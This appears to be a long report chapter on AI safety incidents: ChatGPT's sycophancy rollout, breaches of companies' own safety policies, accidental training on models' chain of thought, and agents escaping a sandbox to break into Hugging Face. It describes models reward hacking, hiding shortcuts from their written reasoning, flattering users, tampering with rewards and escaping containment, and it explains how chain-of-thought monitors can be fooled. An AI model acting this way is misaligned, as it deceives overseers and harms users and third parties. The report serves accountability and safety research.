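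The Lines complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous", although OpenAI was writing about an update released weeks after the conversations in question. A company that expects its admissions to be used against it in this way has a reason to admit less about later failures.

### Commercial pressure or trust in the numbers

OpenAI explains the launch by saying that staff trusted measurements over impressions, and a good deal of evidence supports this. The company had no sycophancy test that could have measured what made testers uneasy. It expected the update to be subtle, so it did not formally announce it, although Altman posted on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI also withdrew the update within days and publicly called the launch a mistake.

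The evidence for commercial pressure is that one of the metrics that favoured the flattering version, how often people came back, was also a measure of business success. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company tracked return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is a fair defence, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and OpenAI cannot tell from return visits alone which reason applies.

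The Decoder concluded that management overrode the team's concerns because engagement took priority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote more cautiously that performance metrics had outweighed those concerns, and they mentioned no deadline or rival product as a reason for the April launch.

Both readings are probably partly right. Staff could trust the A/B test in good faith, but OpenAI had chosen the test's metrics partly because it wanted ChatGPT to grow. Commercial pressure may have made a more flattering model look like a better product before anyone raised a concern, in which case nobody needed to ignore a warning for the sake of revenue. The return to GG is clearer evidence of a trade-off, because by then OpenAI knew about the flattery and accepted some of it to keep a more capable model.

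Plaintiffs allege a more deliberate choice, but their most specific claims concern GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. The Lines complaint alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards to "prioritize engagement". He was criticizing a change to the rules for conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI also made shortly before that launch. Even if these claims are true, they do not establish why OpenAI released HH a year later.

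States have since sued OpenAI over sycophancy. Florida alleges that it is a design feature meant to prolong conversations, which the state says give OpenAI training data and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions. In October 2026 eight more states sued, alleging that OpenAI had engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and that no system could be perfect.

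Internal documents could settle more of this dispute than either side's statements. In June 2026 the New York attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a multistate investigation. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that the investigators wanted material on sycophantic behaviour and on how the company keeps users engaged. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively".

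### The promised changes by 2026

GPT-5, which OpenAI made the default model in August 2025, was less sycophantic and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

OpenAI also began measuring the harm it had overlooked. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

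GPT-4o itself was harder to remove. OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. It finally withdrew the model on February 13, 2026, citing declining use. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. But The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. If that account is right, OpenAI reported selectively, giving the public only the less embarrassing of two reasons.

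The promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because outsiders can test a released model but seldom learn about an update that a company held back. The incentives behind the April decision remained. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI could make its promise easier to verify by publishing, with each update, the concerns its testers raised and why it launched anyway.

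## Breaches of companies' own safety policies

Policy noncompliance is a developer's failure to do what its own safety policy says. Many frontier developers publish a policy that names dangerous capabilities, describes how the company will test for them, and lists the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Some failures break no written rule. For example, OpenAI broke none of its launch rules when it released the flattering version of ChatGPT, because none of them covered flattery.

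A developer can breach its policy by testing late or badly, releasing a model without the required safeguards, skipping an approval, or failing to publish a promised document. Outsiders can notice a missing document, but they usually learn of a late test or a skipped approval only if the company or an employee discloses it.

### Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an unusual amount about its own compliance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from September 2023 and covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. One executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is in charge of carrying it out.

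The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 let staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Jared Kaplan, of possible breaches. According to the whistleblower group AIWI, staff did so through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Complaints about Kaplan went to Anthropic's president. AIWI said the channel was only for breaches of the policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies.

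In February 2026, Anthropic gave staff more ways to report violations and let them ask informally whether something might be one, according to an announcement on its policy page the next month (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lets staff choose who receives a complaint, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any violations it confirms, keep a record, and protect whoever made the complaint from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

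The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. This is a strength because managers cannot keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it. Anthropic must also tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Under the policy, the company "may" tell the public about such a breach but does not have to, and it is not required to publish even the number of reports.

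The officer also has conflicting duties. They propose changes to the policy, interpret it, approve decisions to develop or release models, and receive complaints that the company has broken it. An employee who thinks a launch broke the rules may therefore be complaining to the person who approved the launch and can decide what the rule meant. A second executive also receives complaints, which reduces this problem, but that executive works for Anthropic too. Anthropic must commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

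### The shortfalls of October 2024

Anthropic first disclosed breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, when it replaced the original version. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported that the company's first compliance review had found a few cases where it had not met "the full letter" of the requirements, and the policy page lists four such cases.

Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing a model's autonomy without amending the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. Some tests had left out standard ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. The policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give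 warning well before a larger model became dangerous, but Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the three-day delay, which staff used to improve the tests. The missing techniques matter more, because a test that fails to draw out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely and said its models were still far enough from the dangerous thresholds, but this reassurance is weaker because it relied on the same set of tests.

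Anthropic dealt with three of the four shortfalls by changing its rules. It extended the testing interval to six months, stopped specifying tests in advance, and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates. It changed its practice only for the missing techniques, by keeping track of such gaps. The company extended the interval because it had found that the three-month schedule pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests, and it dropped the sixfold buffer because it had found that nobody could yet predict a precise buffer with confidence. A rule that makes testing worse should be changed, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company changed a rule for that reason or because it was inconvenient.

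The disclosure compares well with TEPCO's practice because Anthropic reported breaches it considered harmless. This let readers see that one of the four breaches was more worrying than the others. Anthropic also did not blame any employee.

### Contractor conversations without filters

Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure in August 2026. The company uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

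About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. The breach occurred because a setting intended only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging. Because the system recorded no warnings, staff could find suspicious conversations only by reviewing the raw transcripts.

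Anthropic later had a Claude model search everything the contractors had typed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it considered other undiscovered problems more likely after finding this one.

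The gap looks like a breach of the policy in force at the time. From October 2024 the RSP allowed lighter safeguards for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, but it still required access controls and monitoring in these cases. Contractors whom Anthropic had not vetted could hardly count as sufficiently trusted users, and the monitoring could not work while logging was off.

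It also undermined the risk assessment in Anthropic's first Risk Report, a document on the overall danger from its models. The report had rated the risk in February 2026 as very low without considering the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised that rating to low.

After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors did not obtain the model itself or any customer data.

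In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) listed further lapses from the August report, including training errors and a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. He credited Anthropic with revealing much that it did not have to, provided it was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal documents and asked it to review part of the draft report. The review criticized the company for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents instead of publishing a more abstract version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but published the report without the incident. A Claude model is not an independent auditor of Anthropic, but the incident was redacted whether or not the model's review is reliable.

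### How revisions changed what counts as a breach

In the original RSP, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under either version, Anthropic would have breached its policy by going ahead with a model that was too dangerous for its safeguards, even if its documentation was thorough.

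Two revisions in 2025 made narrower changes. In March, Anthropic added new capability thresholds but dropped a commitment to have the tests for each safety level ready by the time it was developing models at the level below. In May, the month it first released models with the biological weapons classifiers, it stopped requiring the security standard for those models to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger.

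Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, went much further. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Many of the company's plans now appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are explicitly "not hard commitments". One goal was to become, by January 2027, as good as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company achieved this in October 2026. If it had missed the date, it would have had to report a missed goal but would not have broken the policy.

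The remaining commitments are mostly procedural. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of competitors, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of its directors. It must also obtain an outside review when a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted. Anthropic still promises to delay only if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match.

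Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also said, when it announced the rewrite, that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings over more than two years. The policy has always allowed for amendment, and the company publishes each new version with a record of the changes.

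Critics object that a company which can rewrite a commitment when it becomes burdensome never has to breach it. Zvi argues that a developer should honour a threshold even when it believes the case "should not count", because commitments exist for such cases. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event.

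The best support for this objection is Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, saying that this tracked the threat more closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, has a section on the change. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also said there that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to deny that its models had crossed the threshold.

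The timing of version 3.0 is also suspicious. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold two weeks later. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model before it was required to, which suggests that it was not only trying to avoid the work.

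Openly amending a policy is different from concealing a breach, and Anthropic lets critics make their case by publishing both old and new versions. But because the policy has been revised, the number of breaches is a poor measure of whether the company has become more careful. A fairer test is whether a decision would have complied with the version in force when Anthropic began work on the model concerned.

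### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Outsiders soon accused Anthropic of breaching version 3.0. That version required the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. For certain riskier models in internal use, the company had 30 days to publish one after determining that a model qualified.

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, the day version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect, and published its risk discussion 42 days later, on April 7. By then some outside companies had been using the model for several weeks. The post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that giving these companies access was probably a public deployment, in which case the discussion was late. The post expresses less confidence that Anthropic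 broke the 30-day rule, because the policy did not say how soon Anthropic had to decide whether a model qualified.

One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means a release to the general public, which had not happened. Others pointed out that Anthropic appeared to treat the April release as triggering the rule in its own documents. Another complained that Anthropic repeatedly implies a commitment, then falls back on the literal wording when people accuse it of breaking that commitment.

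According to the post, the delay itself mattered little, but an organization unable to follow its own checklist would struggle with harder decisions. Anthropic has since reworded the rule on internal models, but the 30 days still run from the company's own determination, so it can postpone the deadline by delaying that determination.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex

Google faced a similar complaint for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised to be open about the safety of its most powerful models, both to the White House in 2023 and to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already tested the model for safety.

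Google published a short model card about three weeks after releasing the model and a fuller one later in April. That August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The main complaint, however, was that the public could use the model for weeks before seeing any test results.

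In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent of the RSP. At that level, the framework requires extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Breaking a published framework can lead to fines under the California law.

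OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, it had said the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI maintained that it had found no such autonomy in the model, citing its tests and its internal safety advisers. But it admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

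The Midas Project answered that one of OpenAI's earlier, weaker models already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI may always have intended this interpretation, but it first published it in the safety report for the model that needed it, so readers of the framework could not have known about it earlier. Openly amending the framework before the launch, as Anthropic does with its own, would have been easier to defend. In July 2026, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder went further and told Fortune (2026) that a model in internal use at OpenAI appeared to have reached the framework's highest level, "Critical", at which safeguards must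 be in place before development continues.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

A breach can stay hidden even from a company's directors, as happened in an older case involving OpenAI and Microsoft. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most powerful models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

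Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

Nobody had told OpenAI's board of directors about the missing approval. According to Keach Hagey in The Wall Street Journal (2025), the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Hagey also reports that Sam Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

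A quarterly report to the board, like the one Anthropic now requires, is meant to prevent such surprises. It would have helped here only if an employee had filed a complaint through the official channel, but the employee in this case raised the matter in a hallway conversation instead.

### Whether companies report only their small breaches

Anthropic's 2024 list supports the suspicion that companies admit only minor breaches, because finishing tests three days late is trivial compared with skipping a safety approval. But the contractor gap was more serious than most of the breaches outsiders have alleged. It lasted eleven months, affected safeguards against biological weapons, and led Anthropic to correct a published risk rating.

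Outsiders also tend to find a different kind of breach, because they work mainly from public documents. The complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Mythos were about late publication, which is not obviously worse than late testing. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint would be more serious if correct, but OpenAI disputes it. People inside OpenAI, not an outside watchdog, brought the India test to light.

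These cases are too few to establish that self-reported breaches are systematically smaller. Nearly all the self-reports come from Anthropic, so they may reflect one company's habits, and a competitor that never examines its own compliance will appear to have a cleaner record. The comparison also omits breaches that nobody found or disclosed. The evidence fits a narrower pattern, in which a company reports a breach after dealing with the problem and concluding that it caused little or no harm. The 2024 shortfalls and the contractor gap both fit this pattern, so neither shows how readily Anthropic would disclose a breach that was unresolved or had hurt someone.

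## Accidental training on models' written reasoning

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that a training process had accidentally scored a model on its chain of thought, or written reasoning. All three companies try to avoid this, because it can teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of its reasoning.

The mistake had no known victims outside the companies, and they disclosed it voluntarily, which makes it the clearest near miss in the public record. However, a developer that has trained on the chain of thought may have damaged some of the evidence it would use to look for harm, whereas the crew at Davis-Besse in 1977 could confirm that their reactor was intact.

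### Why developers leave the chain of thought alone

Each training task is part of an environment, which also includes tools and a grader that scores the model's attempt. The grader is supposed to receive the finished work but not the reasoning behind it.

Research OpenAI published in 2025 illustrates the value of models' written reasoning. Researchers gave a model unfinished software and told it to make all the tests pass. A monitor that read the model's reasoning, actions and final output was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the model found two reward hacks that affected nearly all of its environments.

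Suppose a model writes "I will change the test so that it passes" and then does so. If the grader can read that sentence, it may give a lower score, and training then makes the whole sequence less common. The model can avoid the penalty either by solving the problem honestly or by changing the test without writing the sentence, and the second is easier when the problem is hard. Zvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues that developers should therefore train only on the output, and never on whatever they use to detect misbehavior.

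Enough training of this kind could make the chain of thought as misleading as the indicator light at Three Mile Island. Staff would read harmless reasoning and wrongly conclude that the model was behaving harmlessly.

Accidentally exposing a model's reasoning to the grader doesn't always change the model. The reasoning may not affect the grader's scores, or the grader may receive it too rarely to matter. A developer that finds such an error therefore has to work out how much training it affected and whether it changed the model. The second is much harder to determine.

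### Three exposures at Anthropic

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, was the sharpest outside critic of Anthropic's record. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three times Anthropic exposed a model's chain of thought (CoT) to training. The first affected Claude Opus 4 and apparently happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid training on the chain of thought at all. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped clear this up.

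In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it publishes with a new model, to clarify that it still had not trained on the chain of thought. The second disclosure came two months later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Redwood quotes. An error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of training samples, mostly near the end of training.

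The third exposure was far larger. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on April 7 with Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of training episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. The error occurred in operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

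Anthropic had therefore found a tiny exposure in Opus 4.6 and missed a large one in the same model. Redwood Research argued that the first discovery should have led the company to rework its process. Redwood also estimated that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would miss an error that affects 1 episode in 10,000 about 99 percent of the time.

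Redwood thought a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it said it was speculating wildly about what had happened inside Anthropic. An inspector would also have needed to know that exposed reasoning was a fault, which may not have been obvious to everyone given the confusion over Opus 4.

Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considered it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or its ability to keep a secret. Its tests gave mixed evidence. The model solved math problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests that the wording did not contain hidden information. But in SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a secret side task undetected, the model's success rate in cases with long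 reasoning rose from about zero to 3.8 percent.

The exposure is a doubtful explanation for that rise, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had made the same error when training Opus 4.6.

Anthropic concluded that this and other errors in developing Mythos Preview posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of capability, but conceded that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". The conclusion about risk is easier to accept because Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on the chain of thought. The company had little confidence that any leading model's chain of thought shows its reasoning completely and accurately, even without this error.

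### The February rollback and the April freeze

Anthropic explained the causes more fully on August 31, 2026, after its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a training process that had been under strain for months.

In February, staff noticed signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview during training. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restored a version of the model from before it learned these habits, and changed the environments. Staff could see the reward hacking in the model's output. The effects of training on exposed reasoning are less obvious, and Anthropic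 did not undo that training.

By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each one, and staff could not filter or fix faults as fast as they appeared. Staff also found that some training runs had accidentally used the chain of thought, though Anthropic did not explain how they noticed. It traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments, and found other problems that it attributed to "messy code accumulating over time".

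In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software while the people responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them. Environments and rewards must now meet an agreed specification, which includes technical protections against exposing the chain of thought. The company also rebuilt its review process and required a new certification for every repaired environment.

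During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its production environments for one or more faults, including broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking, and reinstated them only after repairs. This figure does not update the 8 percent disclosed in April, which was the share of episodes with exposed reasoning.

Besides wasting training runs, such faults can make a model misbehave. In a later experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. None of the released models Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved as much. The experiment used a far higher concentration of flawed environments than normal training does,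 so it cannot measure the harm from the flaws Anthropic missed, but it does support the decision to spend a month looking for them.

### OpenAI's scan of past training

OpenAI disclosed a similar error in May 2026. It had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and used it to scan earlier runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the scan found that graders had read the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader for that model scored 1.5 percent of attempts.

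OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Its main evidence was that access to the models' reasoning had made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that a measure of how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from that reasoning had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got the same result, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

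OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. The reviewer mostly agreed with the conclusion and wrote that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the error had raised about using these models.

The remaining concern was about rare behaviour. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 1 of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those attempts, training might stop the model from mentioning the wish without removing the wish itself. An average measured over all the model's reasoning would barely change. Redwood estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the error had suppressed something of this kind.

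Even this small share of training may matter, because OpenAI trains on an enormous scale. The penalized attempts in this example would make up only 0.0015 percent of the total, but Redwood thought this could plausibly be more training than almost any published experiment on the subject had used. OpenAI had left out the scale of its training because the figure was commercially sensitive. It reported several experiments in which training on the reasoning did not change the properties that staff examined, and all but one of them used more such samples than the affected models had seen. Redwood found these experiments convincing for the properties they tested, which did not include rare admissions of bad intent.

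Redwood also acknowledged how much its review relied on trust. It found OpenAI's case very reasonable if the missing details were favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed the company had chosen its evidence selectively.

### Google's measurement

Google supplied the clearest evidence that this kind of error can change a model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Dragan and Popa gave this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

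The model's use of words associated with reward hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 percent, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have mistaken the fall for good news.

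For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, about 11 were silent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, there would have been 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Google measured these quantities differently, so the totals are only illustrative, but they suggest that the fall in telltale words greatly overstated any improvement.

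Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the exposure, rather than training in general, caused the drop.

The result came from a small run that was not part of any production model, so it does not show how much reasoning Claude or GPT-5.4 now leaves out. Google's grader penalized shortcuts, which the model's reasoning would reveal, whereas the reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed to their graders may have had little effect on the scores. The figures also do not show that the model meant to deceive anyone, since it may only have learned to avoid certain words. Even at the end of the run, it still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts.

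### Whether one company's disclosure helped another

Anthropic's April disclosure almost certainly came too late to prevent OpenAI's error, because OpenAI made its own disclosure only about a month later and had already released some of the affected models. Anthropic's disclosure could have prompted OpenAI to search its past runs, but in its review, Redwood credits the discovery to the new detection system and does not mention what led OpenAI to build it.

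The earlier disclosures about Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 gave competitors more time. They were precursors, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. Any developer that trained models in a similar way could have responded by inspecting its own graders, but no public evidence shows that any did. Google's measurement would have been most useful in April, when Anthropic could not tell whether its error mattered, but Google did not publish it until October.

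Outsiders could not tell which companies had the problem. In the same article that criticized Anthropic, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding training on the chain of thought. OpenAI then disclosed the same kind of mistake, but for a few weeks Anthropic had looked more careless, partly because it had reported first.

Repairing the graders may not remove the effects, because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview was trained on transcripts from earlier models, in a chain going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research raised the same concern about OpenAI and thought that training on earlier models' output could plausibly matter more than the accidental exposure. It warned activists and company staff not to focus too much on the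 accident.

### People, process and pace

None of the three companies blamed an individual. Anthropic came closest when it admitted in August that human reviewers had dismissed as false positives some environments that its monitors had flagged, which left flawed environments in training too long. It did not say how many valid warnings the reviewers had dismissed, or whether any involved exposed reasoning.

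The reviewers were the operators in this case, and Anthropic also described their working conditions, including the growing backlog. Its remedies are stricter criteria for dismissing a warning and work with environment owners to make the monitors more precise. The second remedy suggests that false alarms were common, and people who see many false alarms tend to dismiss real alarms too. In April Anthropic had reported that a key component of its monitoring caught about 90 percent of a set of realistic reward hacks. That is a good detection rate, but it doesn't measure how many sound environments the monitors also flagged, which an outsider would need to know to judge the reviewers fairly.

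Redwood Research also blamed the process, guessing that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning hidden in all of them. Anthropic's new specification and certification would address that problem, although the company has not published results showing that they work.

Anthropic acknowledged that the pace of production was a cause, writing that it had been making environments "at a more rapid pace than ever", faster than its systems could vet them. FENOC made a similar admission only after its reactor was badly damaged. Anthropic imposed its freeze before any known harm from the exposure and gave up a month of changes to its training environments, which is evidence that it did not always put speed first.

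But the freeze came too late for Mythos Preview, which outside companies were already using. Anthropic also described the pace as a capacity problem, without mentioning launch dates or competitors. It has not said who decided to keep adding environments while the reviews fell behind, or whether anyone objected.

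## OpenAI's agents and the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took private data and code, so this was a breach, not a near miss. But agents had misbehaved in similar ways for two months beforehand, and some OpenAI staff had noticed.

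The fullest account is a 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, summarizes the report and in places goes further. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the break-in, and two outside research groups studied the week it happened. Outsiders have therefore checked what the agents did in July much more thoroughly than what OpenAI's staff knew and decided before then. The public mostly has only OpenAI's own account of those earlier decisions and what staff knew when they made them.

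### The test and the package server

The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must attack flawed software and retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using the models for hacking.

The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on a server inside its own network. That server could reach the internet to download packages. This was a reasonable convenience, but it made the sandbox only as secure as the package server. OpenAI had also given many agents the same login to the server.

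Two models took part in the break-in. The main one was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

### Warnings from May to early July

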